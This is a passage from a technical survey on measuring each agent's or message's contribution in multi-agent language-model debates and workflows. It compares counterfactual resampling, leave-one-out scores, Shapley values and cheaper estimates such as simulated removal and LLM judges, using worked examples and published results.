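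C3 needs to reproduce only the distribution of the original random numbers, not the numbers themselves. But if sixteen continuations started from the same seed, they would use the same random draws and would not be independent. Comparing restored copies with each other would not reveal this fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing restored runs with unedited originals. For a debate, this could mean checking that resumed and uninterrupted debates succeed equally often.

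Even a complete text record may not restore the model's internal state exactly. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested this on school mathematics by cutting a model's answer at a token where the model had nearly chosen another, then estimating that token's credit. Repeating the measurement from the saved internal state changed the sign of 9–23% of the estimates, counting moves to or from zero. Feeding the text back in raised that rate by 14–28 percentage points. The errors averaged about zero, and they disappeared when Matteson used software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on which other requests are running.

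Averages over many messages should therefore be reliable, but the credit assigned to a single message may not be. Resampling a whole message is probably less disruptive than Matteson's cuts, because a debating agent also starts each reply in the original run by reading its prompt as text.

### Fresh randomness and the same randomness

C3 redraws every chance event after the inserted message, so it measures how often the group would succeed from that point. In causal inference, this is an interventional quantity. A counterfactual in the strict sense is what would have happened in this particular debate if A had written something else and every chance event had turned out the same way.

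To keep chance fixed, researchers write the choice of each token as

$$x = \arg\max_v\,(\lambda_v + U_v),$$

where $\lambda_v$ is the model's logit for token $v$ and $U_v$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. They work out which noise values are compatible with the token that the model actually produced, change the prompt, and choose again with that noise.

Suppose C can answer only 190 or 215. It answers 190 in 40% of runs after A's actual message and would do so in 70% after a clearer one, so the interventional effect is 30 percentage points. In the recorded run, C answered 215, so its noise was among the 60% of draws that lead to 215. The clearer message turns half of those draws into 190, so the chance that C would have switched in this run is 50%. Averaging over all runs recovers the 70% rate, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. But the 50% depends on the assumed form of the noise.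 If C's answers to the two messages were independent, the same 40% and 70% would imply a 70% chance of switching.

Matching noise token by token can also produce nonsensical counterfactuals. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. If the agent meets a lion instead, and option 2 now means facing it, keeping the token-level noise makes the agent more likely to pick option 2, so a cautious agent can become reckless just because the label is the same. They propose keeping the noise at the level of a chosen description of the action, such as cautious or courageous, and then drawing an action that fits. They prove that these counterfactuals also average to the interventional distribution.

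For a debate, the description might be the agent's final answer or the mistake it makes. A description has to be chosen because once two versions of a reply differ by a word, their later tokens no longer line up. Fresh resampling doesn't require this choice and is enough to estimate an average contribution. Keeping the same randomness matters mainly for assigning responsibility for one particular outcome.

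### How C3 performed

Chen and colleagues tested the rankings on a two-agent chain in which a Reasoner plans the solution to a mathematics problem and an Actor carries it out. For each problem, they ranked four alternative plans using four continuations per plan, then ranked them again using sixteen new continuations per plan. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two sixteen-continuation rankings. A learned critic, which predicts a plan's value from its text, had a rank correlation of 0.29 and remained well below C3 after training on four times as much data.

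The critic was a small text encoder that used no runs at test time, whereas C3 used sixteen per problem. A stronger predictor might do better. The correlations also cover only the 79 of 100 held-out problems for which all the estimates produced a ranking. A problem that the team always solves or always fails gives no ranking.

The estimates were less reliable in longer workflows. When Chen and colleagues split the four continuations into two pairs and ranked the opening messages with each pair, the rankings correlated at 0.64 on the two-agent chain, 0.16 on a three-agent chain and 0.01 on a ten-agent chain. This is mainly because the alternative opening messages differed less in value. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, so it hardly matters which restatement the other agents read.

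The 8.28-point training gain comes from the two-agent chain with each message limited to 512 tokens. Accuracy on MATH500 problems was 82.8% with C3 and 74.5% with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team already scored 88.5%. C3 raised this to 89.5%, and MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training became unstable. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from learning to finish within 512 tokens. The 2,048-token comparison has only one trained model per method, so its half-point difference is also weak evidence.

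None of the six workflows in these experiments is a debate. Four are chains, and in another the Reasoner and the Actor take two turns each. In the last, two solvers work separately from the same plan and another agent combines their results. None ends in a vote. A vote may hide the effect of a single message, so the reliability figures could well be lower in a debate.

### What it would take in a debate

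A debate with five agents and three rounds, counting the opening answers as a round, has 15 messages. For each message, the experimenter draws four alternatives and continues the debate four times from each, leaving the other replies from that round unchanged.

| Round of the message | New messages per credited message | Total for five agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 + 16 × 10 = 164 | 820 |
| 1 | 4 + 16 × 5 = 84 | 420 |
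| 2 | 4 | 20 |

The total is 1,260 generated messages, 84 times as many as in the original debate, and it grows with more agents. A message in the last round needs no continuations, because the experimenter can just recount the votes.

Even this effort leaves a lot of noise. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score after a given message and $B = nc$ is the number of continuations spent on one credited message, the noise in each credit has variance

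$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)c} = \frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}.$$

The first term comes from the alternative's own runs and the second from the baseline. Across their six workflows, Chen and colleagues measured noise variances of 0.90 to 1.07 times this prediction. For a group that is right half the time, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, so with $n = 4$ and $B = 16$ the variance is 0.083 and the standard deviation is 0.29. The −0.08 for A's bare 190 is therefore indistinguishable from zero.

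The formula also treats the four alternatives as fixed. A different four would produce a different baseline, which adds error when the aim is to compare a message with the agent's average. Reducing the continuation noise alone to a standard deviation of 0.05 would take about 533 continuations per credited message, or about 40,000 generated messages for the whole debate. Crediting only A's opening reply to that precision would take about 5,300 generated messages.

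## Removing whole agents: leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Measuring what each message contributes takes many reruns, and in practice we often only need to know whether the group would do better or worse without a particular agent.

### The two scores

Let $N$ be the full set of agents and $n$ their number. The leave-one-out (LOO) score of agent $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

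the group's expected score with everyone present minus its score when only $i$ is missing. The −5.4 points for the weaker agent in the debates that Cui and colleagues ran is a LOO score.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also takes smaller groups into account. Imagine that the agents join an empty group one at a time, in random order. Each agent changes the group's expected score by some amount as it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

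$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$S$ is the set of agents that joined before $i$, and the fraction is the share of the $n!$ orders in which exactly those agents join before $i$. With three agents, the fraction is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each $S$ containing just one other agent, and 1/3 when $S$ contains both. In that last case, the change from adding $i$ is its LOO score.

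The order of joining is used only for averaging and is unrelated to who speaks first. In a debate, all the agents in a coalition write at the same time, so $v(S)$ depends only on which agents take part. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that workflows with an order of execution are different, because the same agents can produce different results when they act in a different sequence.

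### A worked example

Suppose agents A, B and C answer multiple-choice questions with four options, and the experimenter knows the expected accuracy of every coalition. With no agents, the answer is a random guess.

| None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The next table shows how much each agent adds as it joins, for each of the six orders.

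| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.55 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| A, C, B | 0.55 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| B, C, A | 0.23 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| C, A, B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| C, B, A | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.343 | 0.168 | 0.018 |
| LOO score | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Both methods rank A first, B second and C last, but C's leave-one-out score is negative and its Shapley value is positive. C lowers accuracy by 10 points when it joins A, by 5 when it joins B and by 2 when it joins both. Its Shapley value is positive only because C joins first in two of the six orders, and C alone is more accurate than a random guess.

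Now suppose that when no agent takes part, a small fallback model answers and is right 40% of the time. C alone is no better than this, so its Shapley value drops to −0.032. The values for A and B also fall by 0.05, because $v(\varnothing)$ has a weight of $1/n$ in every agent's Shapley value. Changing $v(\varnothing)$ can therefore change the sign of an agent's Shapley value, as it does for C once $v(\varnothing)$ exceeds 0.305, but it never changes the ranking or the LOO scores.

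The ranking can change if the fallback model also replaces absent agents in the larger coalitions, because this alters most of the table. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of baseline to evaluate the parts of a single agent. It divides the agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, and runs all 16 combinations in which each module uses either the model under test or a small default model, Llama3-8B. The four Shapley values then sum to the tested model's advantage over Llama3-8B.

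An experimenter would have trouble determining whether C's contribution is positive or negative with either measure. With 100 independent runs of each coalition, the standard error is 0.058 for C's LOO score and 0.030 for its Shapley value, if the accuracy of random guessing is known exactly. The Shapley estimate is less noisy because it averages several comparisons. Scoring all three agents takes 700 runs for Shapley and 400 for LOO, but using 700 runs for LOO would only reduce its standard error to 0.044.

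### The axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule for dividing the group's score has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the agents' shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. In the example, they add up to 0.78 − 0.25 = 0.53.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share.
- Null player: an agent that never changes the score receives nothing.
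- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each agent's share is the sum of its shares of those two. An experimenter can therefore calculate shares separately for mathematics and history questions and combine them.

*SAVOIR* (2026), which applies the Shapley value to the utterances in a conversation, states efficiency in this form. Game theorists often set $v(\varnothing) = 0$ by convention, so the shares add up to the full score $v(N)$. That convention doesn't suit a debate in which even a random guess scores 25%. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* treats the shares as adding up to the whole reward, but it also allows a frozen model to replace the absent agents. The shares can add up to the whole reward in that case only if the frozen model scores zero by itself.

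LOO satisfies symmetry, the null player property and additivity, but not efficiency. In the example, the LOO scores add up to 0.29, so 0.24 of the group's gain over guessing is not assigned to any agent. This matters when dividing a reward among the agents, but much less when only deciding whether to remove C.

Before language models took part in debates, researchers applied the Shapley value to formal models of debate, which are graphs of arguments that attack one another. In *Coalitional games for abstract argumentation*, Bonzon, Maudet and Moretti (2014) treated each argument as a player. In one of their examples, argument 1 attacks argument 2, which attacks argument 3, and the value of a set is the number of its arguments that no other member of the set attacks. Arguments 1, 2 and 3 then have Shapley values of 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

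They then added a rule that an argument may enter the debate only if it attacks an argument already there or is attacked by one. Under this rule, arguments 1 and 3 can never be the only two in the debate. Leaving out the two orders that begin with this pair changes the values to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which moves argument 2 from last place to first. The ranking therefore depends on which coalitions the experimenter treats as possible.

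Amgoud, Ben-Naim and Vesic (2017), in *Measuring the Intensity of Attacks in Argumentation Graphs with Shapley Value*, treated attacks as the players and divided among them the strength that an argument loses. They replaced additivity, which makes no sense in that setting, with the requirement that an attack receive the same credit under two methods of judging arguments if its marginal effects are the same under both. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement again makes the Shapley value the only solution.

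### When either of two agents would be enough

Deleting attacks one at a time can miss the effect of those that overlap, just as it does with messages. In an example from Amgoud and colleagues, two arguments attack a third, and either attack is enough to defeat it. The Shapley value gives each attack half the credit.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose A and B can each solve a problem alone, and nobody else can, so $v(\varnothing) = 0$ and $v(\{A\}) = v(\{B\}) = v(\{A,B\}) = 1$. Both LOO scores are 1 − 1 = 0. A adds 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, which averages to a Shapley value of 1/2, and B has the same value.

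A LOO score of zero can therefore mean either that an agent is useless or that another agent can do its job. An experimenter who saw two zeros and removed both agents would reduce the score from 1 to 0. In another example from Amgoud and colleagues, an argument faces three attacks. Either of the first two would defeat it alone, and the third alone would halve its strength. Deleting any single attack changes nothing, but the Shapley values are 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, so the third attack has the lowest value, as it should because it is the weakest.

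Dividing credit equally has a drawback too, because a perfect duplicate of a sufficient agent receives half the credit and reduces the original agent's share from 1 to 1/2. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* claims that an agent earns almost nothing by duplicating another's work. That is true of an agent that always joins second, but the Shapley value also counts the orders in which the duplicate joins first.

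### What else changes when an agent leaves

Removing an agent from a debate removes both its arguments and its vote. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of the field, lists majority voting as the most common way to settle the answer, at 46.4%. Suppose each agent answers two-option questions correctly with probability 0.7, and the agents never influence one another. The majority of three agents is right 78.4% of the time. With two agents, both are right 49% of the time and they split 42% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the pair is right 70% of the time, and each agent's LOO score in the group of three is 0.084. If a tie counts as a failure, the pair is right 49% of the time, and the LOO score is 0.294.

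LOO scores also depend on whether the group has an odd or even number of agents. If a coin toss breaks ties, four such agents reach 78.4%, the same as three, so every agent in a group of four has a LOO score of zero. Comparing LOO scores between groups of three and groups of four would suggest a difference between the agents that doesn't exist. The Shapley value averages over odd and even group sizes, but it still depends on the rule for ties.

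Removing an agent also reduces the total computation. In a debate with three rounds, counting the opening answers as a round, five agents write 15 replies and four agents write 12. Each remaining agent also has one fewer reply to read. A drop in accuracy may therefore come from having fewer attempts at the question, rather than from losing that particular agent. To check this, the experimenter can replace the removed agent with another copy of one of the remaining agents, which keeps the number of agents and rounds the same.

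If all the agents are copies of one model with the same prompt, replacing one with another copy changes nothing on average, and the ordinary leave-one-out score measures the value of one more copy. By symmetry, the copies have equal Shapley values. Differences between their estimated scores are noise, except for any effect of the order in which their replies appear in a prompt. Scores for whole agents are therefore informative mainly when the agents differ in model, prompt or information.

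Removing an agent can also change how long the debate lasts. In one set-up that Lu and colleagues tested, agents stop once they reach a consensus threshold of 0.7. If this is the share of agents that must agree, a group of five needs four matching answers to stop, while a group of four needs three.

The Shapley value also requires the accuracy of an agent debating alone, so the experimenter must decide whether a lone agent answers once or reconsiders for as many rounds as the full group. The choice could matter for a model like Llama-3.1-8B, which often changed its answers in the reflection control. LOO avoids this problem in groups of three or more, because removing one agent leaves at least two.

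Removing an agent from a debate does not affect the others' opening answers, which they write before reading each other's. The experimenter can reuse those answers and rerun only the later rounds, which saves computation and eliminates one source of noise. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* similarly recommends that, for teams that act in sequence, the experimenter replay the recorded run up to the removed agent's first turn and regenerate the rest.

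Debates also avoid a common problem in pipelines, where removing one agent can stop the whole system. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values for seven agents that trade stocks. Three analysts report to three agents that write optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and a trader makes the decision, so removing the trader leaves no trade to evaluate.

Xia and colleagues prune coalitions that cannot function. Lu and colleagues say the usual convention is to give such coalitions a value of zero, but they object that this may confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. Any subset of debating agents can still produce an answer, unless the debate depends on a separate judge.

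### Intervention, weighting and metric

Besides the intervention and the metric, a score depends on how much weight each coalition receives. Lu and colleagues combine all three in one formula. If $b$ is the intervention and $S$ is the set of agents that have already undergone it, the score is

$$\phi_i^b = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_i(S)\,\bigl[v_b(S \cup \{i\}) - v_b(S)\bigr],$$

where $v_b(S)$ is the expected value of the metric after the intervention on $S$. LOO puts all the weight on the empty set, so every other agent stays as it was. The formula measures the effect of the intervention, which means that a useful agent has a negative score under removal.

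Two other weightings take the structure of the team into account:

- The Owen value divides the agents into groups in advance and averages only over orders in which the members of a group join one directly after another.
- The Myerson value uses a graph of who communicates with whom, and treats agents in a coalition as working together only if a chain of links within the coalition connects them.

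If B and C form a group in the worked example, only four of the six orders remain, and the Owen values are 0.390 for A, 0.145 for B and −0.005 for C. C's contribution changes sign again, this time because of the weighting. In a debate where every agent reads every other agent's messages, the Myerson value equals the Shapley value.

To test how much these choices matter, Lu and colleagues ran teams of GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks: crafting tasks in Minecraft, office tasks, research questions over a fixed set of documents, and competitive programming. The teams had four or five workers. The workers communicated in one of four patterns:

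- Independent: they work separately.
- Decentralised: they share their findings with all their peers after each round.
- Centralised: an additional agent, the orchestrator, assigns the work and assembles the answer.
- Hybrid: there is an orchestrator, and the workers also communicate with each other.

Lu and colleagues estimated the scores on 100 tasks per benchmark, with three runs of each configuration, and tested the resulting rankings on 200 other tasks.

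The decentralised pattern is the closest to a debate, but its agents still had specialised roles. In the programming team, only the Coder could write the solution and only the Tester could run it. In the Minecraft team, only the Validator could declare a task impossible. In a debate, every agent can usually attempt the whole question, so each one is easier to replace.

The same agent could score very differently under different interventions. Removing the Coder lowered the success rate by a Shapley average of 0.62 in the independent pattern and 0.64 in the decentralised one, whereas improving its prompt raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. Removing the orchestrator lowered success by 0.16 to 0.34, but switching its model to GPT-OSS-120B made little difference, with changes between −0.04 and +0.03.

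HiveMind rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest Shapley value under removal. Lu and colleagues compared this approach with ranking agents by the effect of improving each one's prompt. When they optimised a single agent, average success was 44.2% if they chose it by the removal scores, 48.0% by LOO on prompt changes, and 49.1% by Shapley values on prompt changes. When deciding which prompt to rewrite, measuring the effect of prompt changes instead of removal made more difference than choosing between LOO and Shapley.

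### How closely LOO and Shapley agree

Lu and colleagues compared the two rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over benchmarks and communication patterns, the correlation ranged from 0.66 when the intervention was model replacement to 0.82 when it was removal. One of their appendices gives 0.63 instead of 0.66 for model replacement.

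Each correlation compares the order of only four to six agents, so a single value is weak evidence, and the averages are more informative. With five agents, swapping two agents next to each other in the order reduces the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and a random order reaches 0.9 or more one time in 24 on average.

When agents were removed, LOO and the Shapley value agreed most closely in teams with an essential agent, such as the Coder or an orchestrator. *Agent That Matters* also reports that LOO is a reliable proxy for the Shapley value in hierarchical systems. It examines MetaGPT, a team of agents organised like a software company, in which the Product Manager was a dominant veto player (in game theory, a member that no coalition can succeed without).

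Part of the reason is that both methods easily identify the essential agent. The essential agent also changes how the Shapley value weights the other agents' contributions. Suppose a team of six scores zero whenever the orchestrator is absent. Any other agent then adds nothing in the half of the joining orders where it precedes the orchestrator. It joins last, which is the full-team comparison LOO makes, in one sixth of all orders, or one third of the orders where it can make a difference. If the orchestrator were always present and only the other five agents joined in turn, each would join last in one fifth of the orders. An essential agent therefore brings the Shapley value closer to LOO. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation among the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average.

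Agreement under removal was weakest on the office tasks, where two of the five workers had identical roles handling customer records and email. The correlation on these tasks was 0.50 in the independent pattern and 0.10 in the decentralised one. Lu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the second of the two workers adds nothing to the full team but is useful in smaller coalitions.

Duplicate roles are probably not the whole explanation. Only two of the five workers had them, yet LOO scored most workers near zero, and the order of such close scores is largely a matter of chance. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced GPT-5.4 in the office team, the decentralised correlation was again 0.10. Lu and colleagues note that the full team's performance had levelled off in this case, which made the workers hard to tell apart. The centralised pattern used the same duplicate roles but still had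 a correlation of 0.90, presumably because the orchestrator dominated both rankings.

The decentralised figures under removal are the most relevant to debates: 0.89 on the Minecraft tasks, 0.95 on programming and 0.10 on office work. The programming team had an essential Coder, whereas a debate rarely has an irreplaceable agent. Agreement in a debate may therefore be closer to the office figure than to the programming one, although Lu and colleagues did not test this.

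Differences in ranking had little effect on the decisions the rankings were meant to guide. Lu and colleagues altered the top agent in each ranking, then the top two, and so on, and averaged the success rate over all these steps. The average was typically about 0.38, and LOO rankings did only 0.004 worse than Shapley rankings. The largest gap in any one setting was 0.040. The average understates the differences somewhat because it includes the original team and the team with every agent altered, which are the same for any ranking.

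Whether an agent's score is positive or negative can matter more than where it ranks. When Lu and colleagues removed the one agent that LOO ranked as the best to remove, success on new tasks rose or stayed the same in 12 of 16 settings. Going by the Shapley average, nearly every agent would be worth keeping, because removing one lowered success in 73 of 80 cases. The agents removed using LOO probably resemble C in the worked example, which beats a random guess but adds nothing to a group that already works.

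### Two metrics, two rankings

The choice of metric can change a ranking even more than the choice of coalitions. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a medical team in which a triage agent assigns each case to specialists, a lead physician summarises their discussion, and reviewers check the result. All the agents originally used GPT-5-mini. The researchers switched one agent at a time to Qwen 3.5 27B and measured the change in diagnostic accuracy on 100 exam questions and in ethical reasoning on 200 others. The scores therefore describe the value of each agent's original model in its role, not the value of having the agent at all.

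The agents rank in nearly opposite orders on accuracy and on the ethics score. Switching the Specialist's model reduced accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement for any agent. The Safety Reviewer was an exception, as switching its model lowered both the ethics score (by 0.08) and accuracy (by 0.010).

On 100 questions, 0.010 is one answer, so the exact order on diagnostic accuracy may be partly due to chance. The follow-up test better supports the claim that the two metrics diverge. Lu and colleagues changed the model behind three agents that seemed to hurt ethics and contribute little to accuracy: the Specialist, the triage agent and the reviewer that examines the doctors' reasoning. The ethics score rose by 4 points while accuracy stayed the same. When they instead removed agents, again up to three and in the order of their ethics scores, the ethics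 score fell by 4.6 points. The model behind an agent can therefore lower the score even when the agent's role is useful.

### Choosing between them

LOO is the better choice for deciding whether to drop one agent from an existing group, because it measures that effect directly. It requires only $n+1$ coalitions, compared with $2^n$ for an exact Shapley value, and all of them are close to the group that someone intends to run. Much of a Shapley value can come from coalitions that nobody would use. With three agents, for example, one third of the weight falls on the comparison between a lone agent and an empty group, which involves no debate.

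The Shapley value is preferable for dividing a reward among the agents, because its shares add up to the group's gain over the baseline. It also credits useful agents that LOO misses because others can do the same work. Such redundancy is likely in debates, where every agent attempts the same question. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between two interchangeable agents. This is a reasonable summary if either might later leave the group, but a designer can't tell from it whether to keep both.

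Some of the evidence cited for the Shapley value supports removal-based measures in general. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a system in which models of different sizes propose strategies, judge one another's proposals and share a memory. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, rarely won the right to do a coding task, but it had a relatively high Shapley value because its judgements and memories helped the others. Counting wins would miss this contribution. LOO would also detect it if no other model could give the same help.

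In a small group, an experimenter can report both LOO scores and Shapley values, because the eight coalitions needed for the Shapley values of three agents include the four needed for LOO. The full table of coalition results is also worth publishing. In the worked example, B's LOO score of 0.08 and Shapley value of 0.168 both suggest keeping it, but the table shows that A alone is right 80% of the time, as often as A and B together and slightly more often than all three.

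## Estimating contributions without rerunning the debate

With five agents, scoring every agent by leave-one-out takes five more runs per question, and computing exact Shapley values takes 30. Researchers have tried to avoid these reruns by asking the agents to ignore a peer whose messages they have already read, by asking another model to predict how a smaller group would do, and by tracing ideas through the transcript of the original debate.

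### Asking agents to ignore a peer

Cui and colleagues' method, IntrospecLOO, estimates the group's result without agent A. After the debate ends, the experimenter asks each of the other agents to "rethink this question by disregarding the response from Agent" A and give an updated answer. The majority answer serves as the estimate, so the method requires one more reply per remaining agent instead of a new debate.

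The difficulty is that A has already influenced the other agents. By the end of the train debate, B has repeated A's point about the 25-minute stop, and C has adopted the answer 190. If the experimenter tells both of them to disregard A, the point is still in B's reply, and they will probably answer 190 again. A's estimated contribution is then zero, even though B and C might have stayed at 215 in a debate without A.

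To test the method, Cui and colleagues ran debates between three, four or five agents. One agent was always the weaker Baichuan2-7B and the rest were copies of GPT-3.5. The agents answered alone and then debated for two rounds. They worked on 200 school mathematics problems, 200 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and 100 short biographies of computer scientists, which GPT-3.5 graded against known facts. The table shows the group's accuracy, in percent, before and after it lost one GPT-3.5 agent.

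| Task | Agents | Full group | Rerun without the agent | Others told to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3 | 76.1 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 81.5 | 77.9 | 79.3 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 84.2 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Exam questions | 3 | 66.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| Exam questions | 4 | 67.1 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| Exam questions | 5 | 65.3 | 64.9 | 66.7 |
| Biographies | 3 | 59.5 | 46.8 | 55.9 |
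| Biographies | 4 | 62.2 | 56.8 | 60.4 |
| Biographies | 5 | 59.5 | 64.0 | 57.7 |

The simulated change has the same sign as the real one in six of the nine cases. In two of the other three, the real change is only 0.4 points, so its sign means little. The size of the change is less accurate, and the simulated accuracy differs from the rerun by 3.9 points on average. Assuming that removing the agent changes nothing would give an average error of 5.1 points, which isn't much worse. The simulation did better when the experimenters left out the weaker agent, with an average error of 1.6 points against 4.1 for assuming no change.

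Cui and colleagues report margins of roughly 2.5 to 3.4 points on the mathematics and biography figures and 4.7 on the exam questions, which they describe as standard deviations over five runs. On that basis, the 5.4-point gap in the three-agent mathematics debate is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same is true of the gap for five-agent biographies. On the exam questions, the standard error of a gap is about 3 points, so the perfect match with four agents is partly luck.

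In the three-agent mathematics debate, the simulation also gave a strong and a weak agent the same contribution, −5.0 points. Simulated accuracy was 81.1% whether the agents ignored a GPT-3.5 agent or the Baichuan agent, while the reruns gave 75.7% and 81.5%, respectively.

Part of the rise to 81.1% comes from the vote. Without one GPT-3.5 agent, the two-agent group's accuracy equals that of the remaining GPT-3.5 agent in both the rerun and the simulation, so ties probably went to that agent. That agent's own accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 81.1%. The extra question might explain this smaller rise, because it gives the agent another chance to check its work. Asking the agents to rethink without naming anyone to ignore could test this, but Cui and colleagues compared their method only with the original debate and the rerun.

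Another group in the same study had one GPT-3.5 agent and three Baichuan agents. Rerunning the mathematics debate without the GPT-3.5 agent cut accuracy from 56.8% to 32.0%, whereas simulating its removal by telling the others to ignore it cut accuracy only to 46.8%. The simulation therefore put the agent's contribution at 10.0 points instead of 24.8, presumably because the weaker agents' answers still reflected some of what they had learned from it. The simulation doesn't always underestimate large effects. In a group with two agents of each kind, removing one GPT-3.5 agent cut accuracy on the exam questions from 59.0% to 32.4% in the rerun and to 31.5% in the simulation.

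Cui and colleagues conclude that the two measures are consistent because nearly all the differences between them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average difference. This is a weak test because the limits are calculated from those same differences, so they widen as the measures disagree more. Newer models have also replaced both models in the study, and may be better or worse at ignoring a peer. The study is now most useful as the origin of simulated removal in debates.

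### Asking a model to predict the result

Lu and colleagues tested a related shortcut on a larger scale. They had a language model judge estimate how well a team would do without certain agents, then ran each of those smaller teams and compared the results with the estimates. The judge is an outside observer, and the teams used tools and had specialised roles, so poor predictions here don't directly refute IntrospecLOO.

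The comparison covered every non-empty coalition, on the same four benchmarks and with the same four communication patterns as their other experiments. For each of four judge models, they calculated a rank correlation between predicted and actual coalition values, and also

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - \hat{v}(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - \bar{v}\bigr)^2},$$

where $\hat{v}(S)$ is the judge's estimate and $\bar{v}$ is the average actual value. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a judge that assigns every coalition the true average. It was negative in 50 of the 64 combinations of judge, benchmark and communication pattern, including all 16 on the office tasks. In those cases, the judge's estimates were worse than using the average for every coalition.

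For the decentralised teams, the closest to a debate, the table gives $R^2$ followed by the rank correlation for two of the judges.

| Tasks | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft crafting | 0.78 / 0.72 | −10.21 / 0.56 |
| Office tasks | −1.10 / 0.84 | −11.30 / 0.63 |
| Research questions | 0.22 / 0.76 | −0.42 / 0.72 |
| Programming | 0.30 / 0.77 | −0.31 / 0.77 |

GPT-5.4 is the stronger model, but its $R^2$ is lower on all four benchmarks. Lu and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5-mini an explicit rubric, having it criticise and revise its first estimate, and taking the majority of three judgements. None of these changes consistently improved the predictions. Taking the majority raised the rank correlation in three of the four communication patterns on the Minecraft tasks, but it tripled the cost and made the estimated values less accurate.

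In most of its errors, the judge predicted success for a team that failed. On individual Minecraft tasks, its predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, a high error rate given that most reduced teams fail these tasks. Coalitions led by an orchestrator succeeded only 11–15% of the time on average, so a judge that always predicted failure for them would have been wrong only that often.

### Why the ranking can survive

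The rank correlations are much better than the $R^2$ values because an error that affects all coalitions equally doesn't change their order. Suppose three coalitions succeed 10%, 15% and 20% of the time, and the judge predicts 55%, 60% and 65%. The rank correlation is 1, but $R^2$ is −120.5.

If the estimated coalition values are in the right order, leave-one-out scores computed from them also rank the agents correctly. Each score is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, and $v(N)$ is the same for every agent, so the most valuable agent is the one whose absence leaves the lowest-ranked group. The signs are also right, because they depend only on whether the full group ranks above or below the smaller one.

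The Shapley value also depends on the sizes of the gaps between coalitions, so it can rank the agents wrongly even when the order of the coalitions is right. In a group of three, A's Shapley value minus B's is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\})\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{A,C\}) - v(\{B,C\})\bigr].$$

| | B | A | A, C | B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
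| Judge's estimate | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The coalitions are in the same order in both rows, but A leads B by 0.025 on the actual values and trails B by 0.03 on the estimates.

Lu and colleagues found uneven errors of this kind. In the programming teams, a coalition without the Coder always scores zero. The judges gave such coalitions at most 0.10 when the agents worked separately, but substantially more when the agents could communicate. These higher scores hide much of the Coder's importance. To measure how evenly the Shapley values divide the credit, Lu and colleagues used a score that is 0 when one agent receives everything and 1 when all receive equal shares. In the decentralised programming team, this score was 0.148 with actual removal and 0.816 with judged removal. In the centralised research team, it was instead lower with judged removal, at 0.155 compared with 0.629.

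Rankings are also less accurate when the actual values are close together. On the research questions, independent agents did uniformly badly across coalitions, while the judges predicted success rates of 0.2 to 0.5. Rank correlations for all four judges were between −0.72 and −0.77. Agents in a debate between similar models may also be hard to rank, because removing any one of them often changes accuracy by only a few points.

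The main advantage of judging is that it costs less. On the Minecraft tasks, running every coalition cost about $264 per communication pattern on average, while judging them all cost $6.70. But when Lu and colleagues removed agents according to the judged rankings, performance was less consistent than with rankings from actual removal. An experimenter could still use a judge to choose which removals to test first, then run those coalitions before relying on a score.

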